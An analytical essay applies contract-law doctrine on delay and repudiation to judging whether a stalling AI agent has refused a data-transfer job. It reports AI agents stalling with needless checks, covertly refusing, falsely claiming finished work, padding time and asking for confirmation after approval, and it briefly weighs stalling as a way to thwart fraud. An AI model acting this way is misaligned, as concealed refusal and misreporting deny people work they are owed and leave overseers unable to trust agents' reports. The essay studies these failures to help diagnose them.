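A plan that a party mentions but does not carry out is also weak evidence that it will not perform. Telford had told the local council that it meant to market some of Ampurius's units to another investor. Lewison thought this "too slender a foundation" for finding that Telford had renounced the contract, because Telford had never acted on the plan. By the same reasoning, one sentence in an agent's trace about dropping a task is weak evidence of refusal if the agent then carries on. The agent in the bank simulation, by contrast, wrote that the transfer would miss its deadline and then ran checks until the deadline had passed.

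The reasonable-person test also fits machines less well than people. A person who promises three times to come tomorrow and stays at home probably does not want to come. A language model may repeat the promise because each reply follows the pattern of the last, without anything that deserves to be called unwillingness. Courts can ignore this difference because they judge what conduct conveys and only need to decide whether the other party may stop waiting. Under this test, a company is as entitled to give up on the agent as Decker was to give up on Goodenow. To find out why the agent stalled and fix the cause, the company needs more than this test.

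### Terminating too early

A party that wrongly treats a delay as repudiation can end up in breach itself. After Ampurius terminated, it did not pay the next deposit due under the contract, and Telford then terminated. Because Ampurius had terminated wrongfully, Telford could keep the first deposit of £421,309 and claim damages for any further loss. The buyers in *Urban I* owed the developer damages because they failed to complete the purchase when the flat was ready. Taylor lost a judgment that had grown to nearly $133,000 with interest.

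A party may cancel over a delay just before the other side performs. Lewison describes an earlier case, *The Hermosa*, in which charterers had waited months for repairs to a damaged ship. On 15 August they demanded that the owners begin the repairs at once. They got no reply and cancelled the charter on 29 August. By then the owners had arranged for another shipyard to do the work, and the ship had sailed for it two days earlier. Repairs began the day after the cancellation, and the ship was seaworthy within seven weeks. Lord Justice Donaldson wrote that the charterers "struck too soon", and the court held that they should have kept asking and waited to see whether the repairs would start.

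Waiting is also risky because a party that does not accept a repudiation remains bound by the contract. The legal news site Mondaq reports a 2025 English appeal in which a company repudiated a contract, and the other side did not accept the repudiation but then failed to meet its own obligations. The company was entitled to terminate, even though it had repudiated first. The late party may also withdraw its repudiation by starting work, as Fleet Nasrullah's owners did when they arranged the breeding in Kentucky.

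A company that uses an AI agent is in an easier position, because it can revoke the agent's mandate at any time and hand the job to another agent or to an engineer without proving refusal. English courts set a high bar for termination partly because it deprives the other party of a bargain, and an agent has no bargain to lose. But if the company stops paying the agent's supplier because the agent has "refused", and a court later finds that the agent was only slow, the company may itself have broken its contract with the supplier.

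Ampurius could have sent someone to the site and learned that work had resumed. The company can likewise check the new server before it cancels the job, in case the transfer has begun.

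## Demands, extensions and deemed refusal

By hour 40, nobody has told the server agent when the records must be on the new server. The company could remove much of its uncertainty by naming a date. Several areas of law let a waiting party set a deadline for an open-ended duty, so that an observer can see if the other party misses it.

### When a party can demand a date

A notice to complete, most common in sales of land, gives a late party a final date for performance. Stannard (2005), in *So What if Time Is of the Essence?*, traces it to the English courts of equity, which were more forgiving about dates than the common-law courts. The equity courts would help a late party that was still ready to perform, but not one whose long delay showed that it had abandoned the contract. The other party could send a warning with a reasonable deadline, and courts took a missed deadline as a sign of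 abandonment. The notice therefore began as a way to learn whether a late party still meant to perform, which is what the company wants to know about its agent.

The other party must already be late when the notice arrives. English courts long disagreed about how late. In *Behzadi v Shaftesbury Hotels Ltd* (1990), a Court of Appeal case, Narges Behzadi had agreed in June 1988 to buy two London hotels for £2.4 million. The seller had a set time to prove that it owned them. Its solicitors wrote on 24 June and 6 July that they would send the land registry's copies as soon as they had them. In late August they still did not have them. Behzadi served a notice and later tried to end the contract. The trial judge held that the delay was not yet unreasonable and that her notice allowed too little time. He ruled that she had wrongly repudiated the contract and could not recover her £120,000 deposit.

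The trial judge had followed a rule from 1951. Under that rule, if one party missed an agreed date, the other had to wait until the delay became unreasonable before serving a notice that allowed a further reasonable time. The Court of Appeal objected that this added a period of uncertain length. According to the case summary *Behzadi v Shaftsbury Hotels*, the court overruled the rule, so the other party can now serve a notice as soon as the agreed date has passed.

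The change does not help someone whose contract never had a date. Such a contract is not breached until a reasonable time has passed, and a notice served before then has no effect. isurv reports that in the Sellafield design case, the Court of Appeal required the sender to show that the other party was already in breach when the sender served the notice. For the server job, where a reasonable time is 10 to 20 hours, a notice at hour 8 would be too early, and one at hour 15 would be open to dispute, but the company could safely serve one after hour 20.

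New York courts have required notice before default. Where the time for performance is indefinite, Miller, a New York judge, wrote that "neither party can put the other in default without notice" that allows a reasonable time. The server agent would be in breach after hour 20 under the English rule, even if nobody had complained, but under Miller's rule it would not be in default even at hour 40, because the company has never set a date. Miller's rule is fairer to an agent that did not know the job was urgent, but it leaves the company to notice the delay.

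### What the notice must contain

According to Stannard, a valid notice to complete must meet several conditions:

- The sender is ready, able and willing to perform its own side.
- The recipient has already delayed unduly.
- The notice states clearly what the recipient must do.
- It allows a reasonable opportunity to do it.
- It warns of the consequences of not doing it.

A careless sender can fail the first condition. Building Law Monthly's *Time of the essence applies to both parties* reports a 2013 appeal in which a party served a notice and then could not perform on the day the notice expired. The notice bound both sides, so the sender was in repudiatory breach. A company that gives its agent until six o'clock must therefore keep the new server available until then.

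The time allowed depends on the job. Contracts for land often set it in advance. In *BDW Trading Ltd v Opticlife Ltd* (The National Archives), a developer selling 59 flats used standard conditions that gave a late buyer 10 working days. A buyer waiting for a custom car body (described below) allowed four weeks. Legal Wires reports a Singapore case in which the court accepted three months for a project that was already far behind schedule.

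The summary *Charles Rickards Ltd v Oppenheim* adds that a court must judge whether a notice was reasonable as of the time the sender gave it. A notice gives the performing party a date it can plan around, which the hindsight test for undated jobs does not.

### Whether ignoring a notice is a refusal

Lawyers disagree about what it proves when a party misses the deadline in a notice. In *Dalkia Utilities Services Plc v Celtech International Ltd* (2006), a dispute over a 15-year agreement, Mr Justice Christopher Clarke wrote that failing to comply is not automatically a repudiation. The breach must still go to the root of the contract. A court treats the missed deadline as evidence that the party does not intend to perform, and weighs it with the other evidence.

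Clarke was following Lord Simon, who had explained in an earlier House of Lords case how a letter could affect a contract's dates even though one party cannot rewrite a contract on its own. Lord Simon said the sender only states what it now considers reasonable and how it will interpret a failure. Stannard adds that when a party ignores its last chance, the other has good reason to conclude that it will never perform.

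In *Alexey Samarenko v Dawn Hill House Ltd* (2011), the Court of Appeal applied this approach to a £450,000 deposit on a house, due on 3 March 2011. The seller's solicitors sent two reminders before the due date. When the buyer did not pay, they allowed five more working days, "failing which our client will treat the contract with you as repudiated". The buyer still did not pay, and the seller ended the contract. The court held that a deposit is so important that failing to pay it after such a notice is "tantamount to a refusal to perform that obligation", as quoted in Estates Gazette. For less important terms, ignoring a notice does not by itself amount to refusal, according to Building Law Monthly's *Notice making 'time of the essence'*.

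Carter, Courtney and Tolhurst (2017), in *An Assimilated Approach to Discharge for Breach of Contract by Delay*, reject this position. They hold that an effective notice makes time essential, so the sender can end the contract when the deadline passes. They cite Australia's High Court, which said in 1983 that failing to comply "evidences a fundamental breach or renunciation". They also find the English view contradictory, because the sender must warn that it may terminate, yet the English judges hold that the missed deadline may give it no right to do so. The warning would then be wrong in law, and the sender might itself repudiate the contract by claiming a right it did not have.

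Under Devlin's rule, shipowners had to wait until a charterer's delay was long enough to frustrate the charter. *A Timely End to Demurrage?* asks whether, after *Behzadi*, they could instead serve a notice and leave after a reasonable time, which can be much shorter.

The English rule usefully stops a party from turning a trivial lapse into grounds for termination just by writing a letter. If the company demanded hourly progress reports and the agent ignored the demand while copying the records, it would be odd to call the job refused. But a notice to move the records concerns the whole job, so both views give much the same result. Clarke's account is still better for judging an agent's willingness, because a willing agent can miss a date if it crashes or if the harness never passes the notice to the model.

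### When tolerance cancels a date

A party that puts up with delay can lose the right to complain about it. In the Court of Appeal's *Charles Rickards Ld. v. Oppenhaim* (1950), a man ordered a body for his Rolls-Royce chassis, to be ready by a fixed date. The builders missed the date. He kept pressing them for delivery, and eventually gave notice that he would cancel unless the car was ready within four weeks. The builders finished after the four weeks had passed, and sued for the price when he refused to take the car.

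Lord Justice Denning held that the buyer could no longer rely on the original date, because the buyer had led the builders to believe he would accept the car late and they had kept working as a result. Lawyers call this waiver, the giving up of a right by words or conduct. But the court thought it most unreasonable for a lenient customer to lose all right to insist on reasonably quick delivery. The buyer's four-week notice set a new date, and the builders lost.

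If the company had told the server agent at hour 20 to take whatever time it needed, the company could not fairly complain at hour 40 about the 20 hours in between, but it could still set a deadline from then on. Asking about progress is different from giving permission to be late, although the Rolls-Royce buyer's case shows that the two can be hard to tell apart when someone keeps asking and accepting the answer. In American sales law, section 2-610 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the Maine Legislature's *Anticipatory repudiation* reproduces, lets a party use its remedies after the other side repudiates, even if that party has said it would wait and has urged the other side to change its mind.

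### Assurances and additional periods

A party cannot use an English notice to complete until the other party is late. Section 2-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a party to a sale of goods act sooner. If it has reasonable grounds for insecurity about the other party's performance, it may demand in writing adequate assurance that the other party will perform. Until it receives that assurance, it may suspend its own performance if that is commercially reasonable. If the other party does not give adequate assurance within a reasonable time of at most 30 days, it has repudiated the contract.

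The company could have made a similar demand at hour 12. By then the agent had run nine checks, six more than it needed, and had moved nothing. The company could not yet prove that the agent was late, but it had grounds to worry. An agent can answer a message in seconds, so an hour would have been more than enough time to reply.

Whether an assurance is adequate depends on who gives it. Under the official comment to section 2-609, a promise from a seller of good repute is sometimes sufficient where a known corner-cutter would have to offer something firmer, such as a guarantee. If the agent has kept its word on earlier jobs, a start time might be enough. If it has broken a promise, the company could reasonably ask to see the first batch of records on the new server.

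The UN sales convention has another device, similar to the German *Nachfrist*. Under Article 47, a buyer may give a late seller an additional period of reasonable length. During that period the buyer can still claim damages for the delay, but it cannot use other remedies unless the seller announces that it will not perform in time. Under Article 49, if the seller does not deliver the goods by the end of the period, or declares that it won't, the buyer may end the contract without proving that the delay was a fundamental breach. This gives the buyer certainty that it would not have under English law, but it must wait during the additional period.

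### Statutes that treat silence as refusal

Some statutes set the consequence of silence in advance, so nobody has to send a demand. Under Canada's *Access to Information Act* (1985), a government institution normally has 30 days to respond to a request for records. Under section 10(3), an institution that fails to give access within the Act's time limits is "deemed to have refused to give access". The institution can extend the 30 days for a reasonable period, for example to consult others or to search a large number of records. It must notify the requester of the extension within the first 30 days and, in both those cases, state its length.

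In February 2011, a lawyer asked Canada's Department of National Defence for records about the sale of military assets. The department extended its deadline by 1,110 days, attributing 230 days to the number of records and 880 to consultations. It had first explained the 880 days as eight times 110 days, because consultations with Canada's foreign affairs department took 110 days on average and the request was about eight times the usual size for that department. According to the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada, which investigates complaints under the Act, National Defence also said the consultations would need only 160 days.

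A trial judge held that there could be no deemed refusal until the 1,110 days ran out. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed this in *Information Commissioner of Canada v. Minister of National Defence* (2015). Chief Justice Noël reasoned that if an institution could choose any extension it liked, the Act would contain no time limit. An institution has to show a link between the reason for an extension and its length. The department had not made a serious effort to do so, and had "acted as though it was accountable to no one but itself". The court found the extension invalid and declared that the department had been in deemed refusal since 5 March 2011.

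The Federal Court can hear only cases of refusal, so without section 10(3) an institution could avoid review by never answering. Under this rule, a requester does not have to prove that officials were hiding anything, and officials gain nothing by stalling instead of refusing. Of the 1,143 orders the Information Commissioner issued between 2020 and early February 2026, 1,004 dealt with delays or extensions and 139 with other kinds of refusal (Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada, 2026).

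But a rule that ignores motive treats an institution that hides records the same as one that has too few staff. National Defence gave the requester the records in September 2013, before its own extension had expired, but was nonetheless in deemed refusal from March 2011. The trial judge also doubted that the rule would speed up the release of records, since the department would have to fight a court case while it processed the request.

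A company could adopt such a rule for its agents. If a job had no result and no valid extension by hour 20, the company's software could pass it to someone else without anyone reading the trace. An agent that found the network running at half speed at hour 18, with copying left that would take 2 hours at normal speed, could claim 2 more hours but not 30. Section 10(3) creates a refusal only "for the purposes of this Part", and the company should limit its own rule in the same way, because a developer who counted every deemed refusal as evidence of unwillingness would include jobs that were late only because a server crashed.

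### A notice to the server agent

Suppose hour 40 falls at 08:00 on a Thursday. The company could send this message:

> It is 08:00 UTC on Thursday. You have had this job for 40 hours, and none of the customer records are on the new server. Copy the first batch by 09:00 UTC and all of the records by 18:00 UTC today. The new server is ready, and your access will stay open until 18:00. If another check is necessary, name it and the risk it addresses. If something is blocking you, tell us which step failed, what the error message was and what you need. If you will not do the job, tell us now. If the records are not on the new server at 18:00, we will give the job to an engineer.

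Ten hours is enough because nine in ten comparable jobs finish within that time even when they include preparation. A typical 4-hour copy would have to start by 14:00. The 09:00 target gives the company something to check early, but missing it would not end the job. The message gives the current time because an agent may have no clock.

The warning avoids the problem that Carter and his co-authors found, because the company can withdraw a job from its agent at any time. The only consequence it sets out for the agent is losing the job. In the bank simulation, agents stalled much longer when threatened with punishment. To enforce rights against the agent's supplier, the company needs to send the supplier a separate notice, because the agent is not a party to their contract.

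The best reply to a demand is to do the task. If the records arrive by 18:00, the agent was late but has not refused. If the trace shows that it started copying at 08:01, with no new information except the deadline, the company can infer that it could probably have started the day before.

The agent may report *a checkable obstacle*, such as an expired password, with the error message attached. The company should test the claim, fix the problem and extend the deadline by the time lost to the problem. Renewing a password might justify an extra 20 minutes but not an extra day. If the password expired in hour 5, the agent also needs to explain why it ran 27 more checks without mentioning it. An obstacle doesn't excuse a party that is really asking for different terms. The buyer in *Samarenko* replied that its lender needed a valuation before it would release the money, and that the seller had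 refused to let the valuer in. The court thought this showed, at most, that the buyer was willing to go ahead with a different contract from the one the parties had made.

After an *open refusal*, the company does not have to wait until 18:00, just as a buyer under Article 47 can stop waiting when the seller announces that it will not deliver in time.

*A new promise*, such as "I will start at noon", does not move the deadline unless the company lets it. In *Samarenko*, the buyer's director said he had told the seller that the deposit would definitely arrive on the last day, but it did not. The company should reply that the 18:00 deadline still stands, so that it does not waive that deadline by accepting a later one. It can then check the new server at noon. A broken promise that the agent could have kept without help would be strong evidence of refusal, as it was in the driveway case.

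*More checks* are stronger evidence of refusal after a notice than before it. At its usual pace, the agent would run seven more by 18:00. Until hour 40, it might have misjudged how much checking the company wanted. Now it knows the deadline and has been invited to name any check it still needs. If it names none and repeats old checks until the deadline passes, innocent explanations for the delay are much less plausible.

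Silence is the hardest reply to interpret, because the agent may have crashed or the notice may be waiting in a queue that the model never reads. The company should first check the trace to confirm that the notice reached the model. It can move the job at 18:00 either way, as a deemed-refusal rule would allow, but if the notice never arrived, the silence is no evidence of whether the agent was willing.

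If a copy is running when the deadline arrives, the company should check how much is left before closing the agent's access, to avoid splitting the records between servers.

### Whether a reminder spoils the evidence

A notice changes the behaviour it is meant to reveal. An agent that would have run checks forever may start copying when it reads "by 18:00", and the company will never see what the agent would have done without the notice.

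Among people, pressing for an overdue response can produce one. The Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *2025-2026 Annual Report* (2026) records 2,259 new complaints about delay. The office stopped 1,930 investigations of all kinds that year, most often because its work had led the institution to respond and nothing was left to investigate. Many of those institutions could evidently respond once pressed, but the figures do not show whether they had been unwilling, overloaded or disorganized.

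A company that wants its records moved sends the notice to bring about this change, but the change does not alter what the agent did in the first 40 hours. The company can judge those hours from the trace as it stood at 08:00 and treat the reply as separate evidence. If the agent then transfers the records promptly, it shows that it will obey a command with a deadline, but it may still have stalled on the earlier command, which had none. If the same agent needs a notice on every job, it does not reliably carry out commands without deadlines, even though it has never missed a final deadline.

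The objection is stronger when a developer wants to know how often an agent stalls if nobody intervenes. The developer can't measure that from runs with a notice alone, and would have to compare them with runs without one. A notice also doesn't always make an agent look more obedient than it is, since the liability notice in the bank simulation had the opposite effect.

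## Telling stalling from questions, checks, inability and open refusal

A deadline shows the company how its agent behaves from hour 40 onwards. For earlier hours, the company has to read the trace, where several other behaviours can look like stalling. The agent may have needed an answer, a check or someone's permission. It may have hung, lost track of the job, or worked with little effort because someone changed a setting. It may also have promised to continue in the background on a system that doesn't support it.

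### Pauses that wait for something

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, sort justified pauses by what the agent lacks.

In a specification gap, the agent lacks information that its next tool call requires. For example, an agent told to give Sarah a bonus at a company that employs two people called Sarah should ask which one. The server agent would have a similar question if there were two sets of customer records. A needed question names the missing item and goes to someone who can supply it, and the agent acts on the answer. The trace should also show that the agent did whatever it could in the meantime, such as measuring the free space on the new server.

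In a verification gap, the agent cannot confirm a fact that its next step depends on, or cannot tell whether its last step worked. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend one limited check, after which the agent either continues or hands the job to a person. Their software polls a system up to five times, half a second apart, and then stops. A genuine safety check therefore has a named risk, a possible result that would change the agent's next step, and an end. The server agent's first three checks fit this description, but the other 27 do not unless something changed between checks.

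An authority gap exists when the next step would make a commitment or a high-impact change that the user has not clearly approved. The agent should prepare everything, state exactly what it is about to do and ask for approval. A reviewer can check for the request, who received it and which rule required approval. Once the agent has approval, it should proceed.

Some agents keep asking for confirmation after the user has approved an action. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 144 simulated personnel and server-administration scenarios. In 120, something was missing and the agent should have paused. In the other 24, the user had supplied everything and explicitly approved the action. GPT-4o completed 19 of those 24 when the prompt told it to proceed efficiently and not delay, but only one when the prompt asked it to avoid guessing and make sure the user wanted to proceed.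 Claude Opus 4.6 completed seven with the first prompt and two with the second. The researchers describe this as a loop of confirmation requests that no earlier consent can satisfy.

They then added a program that inspected each tool call before it ran. GPT-4o completed 22 of the 24 approved tasks, and all seven models blocked between 87.5% and 91% of the hazardous actions, compared with 51% to 80% under the first prompt. But the prompt in this condition also told the agent not to ask again once the user had agreed, so the results do not show how much of the improvement in approved tasks came from the program rather than from that instruction.

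### Why a completion score hides the reason

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that common benchmarks cannot distinguish a principled pause from a silent failure, because they score only whether the agent finished. In AgentBench's database tasks, the grader compares the final state of a table with the correct one, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, an agent that takes extra turns to verify something risks reaching the step limit and scoring nothing. They also cite a finding that an agent returning empty responses scored 38% on another benchmark, τ-bench.

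If a grader of this kind checked the new server at hour 40, it would give the same score of zero to an agent waiting for a required approval, one that had crashed and one that had stalled. Developers who train or select agents on such scores have no reason to prefer the one waiting for approval.

The argument holds for graders that look only at results. Someone who reads the trace may still be able to make the distinction, since the trace can contain the unanswered approval request. But Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that a correct pause and a crash look the same from outside unless something records the unmet condition. Their program records it only when the agent attempts a tool call, so it records nothing if the agent decides in its reasoning not to make the call.

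*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that gives agents credit for correct pauses. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should act in one version of each pair and refuse or ask in the other, which differs by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment. The changes cover eight situations, including a missing detail, a failed tool and conflicting evidence. A program checks the trace for the critical action, and a language model judges the final reply. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

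The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly. On average, the models passed 81% of the tasks in which they should have acted and 59% of those in which they should have abstained. They did worst when the evidence conflicted and best when they lacked a suitable tool. Liu and colleagues tested models available by May 2026, so the scores may understate what newer ones can do.

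The paired design can also distinguish needed questions from unneeded ones. Asking which customer records to move is correct if the company has two sets and a failure if it has one, even if the question is worded identically.

Liu and colleagues do not count a silent halt as abstaining. In 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent did not take the critical action, but it also did not refuse or ask a question. These runs resemble stalling because the user gets no signal to act on, though here the agent was right not to go ahead and its only mistake was not saying so. In another 2.6%, the agent took the critical action and then claimed to have held back. The benchmark scores each run by how it ended, so it cannot show how long an agent would have kept postponing.

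### Hangs and forgotten tasks

When an agent hangs, the trace usually stops at a tool call with no result. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code, its coding agent, lists a crash in the permission dialog when one agent in a team requested permission to use a tool. In such a case, the agent could appear from the trace to be waiting for a person who never saw the request. Anthropic also fixed a fault that left a login process hanging when another program was using the same port. The company should therefore check both that the agent sent its request and that someone received it.

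A slow model can also look like a hung one. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the Claude Code screen appeared frozen, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The harness's records would show whether the model was still producing text. The server agent kept starting new checks, so a single hang cannot explain its 40 hours, but a tool that failed at every attempt to copy might explain them.

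An agent can also lose track of a task while it works on something else. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for the ability to remember and carry out an intention at the right time. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested this ability in eight models by giving them an ongoing activity over a simulated week, along with other tasks that fell due during it. The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, scored 65.1% on F1, which penalizes both missed and mistimed tasks. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) adds that an agent can remember the right intention and still not act on it at the right time.

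A forgotten task typically disappears from the agent's plans and notes, and the agent returns to it when reminded. The server agent kept checking things related to the transfer, so it had not forgotten the job entirely, but it may have forgotten what it had already established. Anthropic describes a bug that caused this kind of forgetting in Claude Code. From March 26 to April 10, 2026, if a session had been idle for over an hour, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn instead of once. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

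A similar fault could produce 30 nearly identical checks without the agent deciding to delay. An agent that paused for 80 minutes between checks might trigger the fault at the first pause. To test this explanation, the company would need the text that the harness sent to the model before each check, because a log of tool calls would not show what was missing from that text.

### Agents that cannot tell how long they have taken

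An agent that does not know that 40 hours have passed may be late without choosing to be. A language model has no built-in clock. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) explains that a model could in theory estimate time from the amount of text it has produced, if it knew its own speed. But it produces nothing between messages, so it has to infer the length of the gap from the next input.

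Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate their own time on 68 tasks in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*. GPT-5's typical estimate before starting was about six times too long. In a separate test on six tasks with many steps, GPT-4o's estimate afterwards was 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes. The models had no timestamps in these tests.

Newer agents do much better when they have a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) ran agents on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, in their usual harnesses and with access to a clock. They told each agent to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours, and measured when it stopped. In separate tests, they asked the agents to predict how long a task would take and to recall how long a finished one had taken.

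| Agent | Stopped within 5% of the requested time | Typical error in following a requested time | Typical error in forecasts | Typical error in recall without time cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2-fold | 2.9-fold | About 2.6-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8-fold | 3.8-fold | 5.4-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9-fold | 2.6-fold | About 2.6-fold |

When the session contained time cues, such as log timestamps and recorded durations of tool calls, recall was far more accurate, and Sol's typical error was only 1.07-fold. If a 2.6-fold error carried over to the server job, an agent without cues could mistake 40 hours for about 15, which is within the 10 to 20 hours the job could reasonably take. This estimate is rough at best, because the recall test used only 23 tasks and most of the largest errors came from short questions.

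A reviewer should therefore find out what time information the agent had. Ignorance of the time is a weak excuse if every tool result carried a timestamp, but a plausible one if the harness removed them all. Even an agent without a clock can count its own steps, though, and 27 repeated checks are visible in its context however long they took.

*AgentTime* also describes agents that filled time on purpose. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of Astra's runs and found that in 14 the agent ran a sleep command after it appeared to have finished. In 74, it went back over earlier work, and some of that review may have been useful. These agents were following an instruction to work for the full period. The server agent had no such instruction, but the company should check the agent's system prompt for anything similar. Sleep commands between the checks would show that the agent was waiting,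 but a gap in the output would not, because the model might have been reasoning.

An agent can also know the time and fail to act on it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models a conversation about a future appointment, such as a medical check-up. The user returned after the date had passed and asked what to do that evening. The agents reliably looked up the date, and some wrote in their reasoning that the appointment was over, but many still told the user to prepare for it. The error disappeared when the software explicitly notified the agents that the date had passed.

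Those models gave advice and did not carry out a long job. Still, the server agent may have read a timestamp at hour 40 without concluding that the job was late. That excuse would be much harder to accept if the harness reported "this job has taken twice the maximum time" instead of only the hour.

### "Lazy" coding agents

Low effort usually ends a task too soon, whereas stalling keeps it open. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reports a case described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Claude Code 80 files to review and fix, and the agent reported that it had finished all 80 when it had opened only 11. The user could detect this by comparing the report with the files it had opened. A stalling agent would have left the job unfinished without claiming otherwise.

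In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become lazy. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to the engineer Ben Vanik. Claude wrote the text of the data report, benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls.

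The agent read 6.6 files per edit from late January to mid-February and 2.0 by mid-March. The team also wrote a script to catch phrases such as "should I continue?" and "good stopping point" and make the agent carry on. The script was reportedly triggered 173 times in 17 days after March 8 and never before.

Readers should treat the script's figures with caution, because the listed categories add up to 149 but the daily counts add up to 176. The team also chose the phrases in response to incidents, so counts of those phrases were bound to be higher in the period when the incidents occurred. The fall in file reading is better evidence because it does not depend on a list of phrases. But the user was also moving from a few parallel sessions to ten or more across several projects, which may have changed the mix of work.

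The audit identified a reduction in the model's reasoning as the cause and linked it to a setting that hid the reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the setting changed only the display. In a later post about another user's sessions, Cherny wrote that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns in which it invented facts, even though the user had chosen high effort.

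Anthropic traced the wider complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced the bug that deleted earlier reasoning. It fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final reply. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

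This explanation covers only part of what the audit found. The ratio of reads to edits had already fallen from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 two weeks later, before any of the three changes. The word limit cannot have affected the audit's data, which end on April 1. Anthropic's February release of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code may have contributed, but the audit does not test that.

The episode shows that an agent can avoid work, ask needless questions and repeat itself because of a default setting or a software bug. Before attributing such behaviour to unwillingness, the company should compare the effort setting, system prompt and harness version with those of earlier jobs that went well. If restoring the old configuration makes the agent work normally again, the changes probably caused the problem, though the agent may still have failed to comply.

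### Promises of work that cannot happen

Suppose the server agent writes, "I'll keep working on this overnight and report back in the morning." On some systems the agent can schedule a job or leave a copy running, but on others nothing happens after the reply until the user writes again. The company can check for a running process, a scheduled task or another agent that has taken over the work. If it finds none, and the system has no way to create one, the agent could not have kept its promise.

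Such a promise is weaker evidence of refusal than the Maine contractor's promises to return to the driveway, because the contractor could have kept those. The agent described a plan it could not carry out. Its promise is still harmful, because the company waits all night for work that nobody is doing. An agent that cannot do a task can also falsely claim to have finished it. According to Nolan, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its Codex agent sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including a change to code that did not exist.

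The company can ask the agent which process is doing the work and when that process will next produce a result. An agent that has started a copy can give an answer the company can check. If the agent finds that nothing is running, it should say so and start the copy during the current session.

### What the wording of a refusal can show

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* presents a refusal taxonomy for single replies that separates explicit from implicit non-compliance. Its coders first decide whether a reply delivers all, part or none of what the user requested, regardless of any claims in the reply about what the model is doing. They count a reply with a stated refusal as compliance if it then gives the answer. For replies that deliver nothing, they record the stated reason: none, a lack of ability, the developer's policy or an ethical objection.

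The researchers applied the scheme to 3,200 replies from 16 models to harmful prompts. The models did not comply in 77% of cases. Of those refusals, 90% were explicit, 70% gave an ethical reason and only 1% claimed a lack of ability. These figures cover single replies to harmful requests, so they don't establish how often agents decline openly during long, harmless jobs such as moving customer records.

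The scheme is useful for separating "I can't write to that server" from "I won't move these records". It works less well when the agent never says that it can't or won't do the task. If coders treated the server agent's trace at hour 40 as one reply, they would have to label it as implicit non-compliance with no stated reason. They would give the same labels to an agent that had frozen, and to the server agent at hour 2, when it still had plenty of time. If the server agent delivered the records at hour 41, the label would change to full compliance.

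The taxonomy leaves out time. Each reply it classifies is complete when the coder reads it, so nothing missing from the reply will be added later. An agent's trace, however, can still grow. A message such as "I'll start after one more check" contains no refusal. If the agent repeats it 30 times, the repetition may be evidence of refusal, but only if the coder reads the messages together with the tool calls and the elapsed time.

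### Why declining openly is different

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should decline openly, with or without giving reasons. If it does help, it should either do its best or make clear where it falls short. It should avoid "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a worse response while implying that it is the best Claude can do. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage on effort in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

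The passage is about quality, but it also applies to delay. Suppose the server agent could start the transfer, decides not to, and reports that verification is still in progress. This falsely implies that it is moving as fast as the job allows. If it instead said "I have finished the necessary checks but have not started copying," it would not be deceiving anyone, but it would still owe the company an explanation.

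OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires models to tell users when they cannot finish a task, so an agent that kept reporting progress on a job it knew it could not finish would break that rule. The *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for Claude set standards rather than describe what models actually do. Anthropic calls its constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, but accepts that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect that vision.

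An open refusal delays the company less than stalling does. If the agent declines in the first minute, an engineer can start at once and finish a typical transfer by about hour 4. If the agent stalls until hour 40, the engineer finishes at about hour 44.

Open refusal also lets the company correct a mistake. The agent may believe the transfer would break a privacy rule that doesn't apply to these records. If it says so, the company can show it the right rule. If it refuses without giving a reason, the company at least knows there is an objection and can ask someone else to look. A concealed refusal leaves the mistaken belief in place, and the agent's judgment replaces the company's without anyone's agreement.

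Concealing a refusal also makes other agents' reports less useful. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's view that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them, both about themselves and about the world. If an agent sometimes writes "still checking" when it means "I won't", the company can no longer rely on that message even from an agent that really is checking, and would have to read the trace of every slow job.

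Open refusal is a better policy than stalling, even for harmful orders, because a developer cannot train an agent to stall only when it is right. An agent trained to stall would also do so when it had misread an honest request, and the user would have no way to notice. In a single case where the agent is right, stalling may work better. Open refusal warns a fraudster, who can turn to another tool, whereas running checks until the opportunity has passed may prevent the fraud. But an agent that declines openly still withholds its help, and it can keep its reasons to itself.

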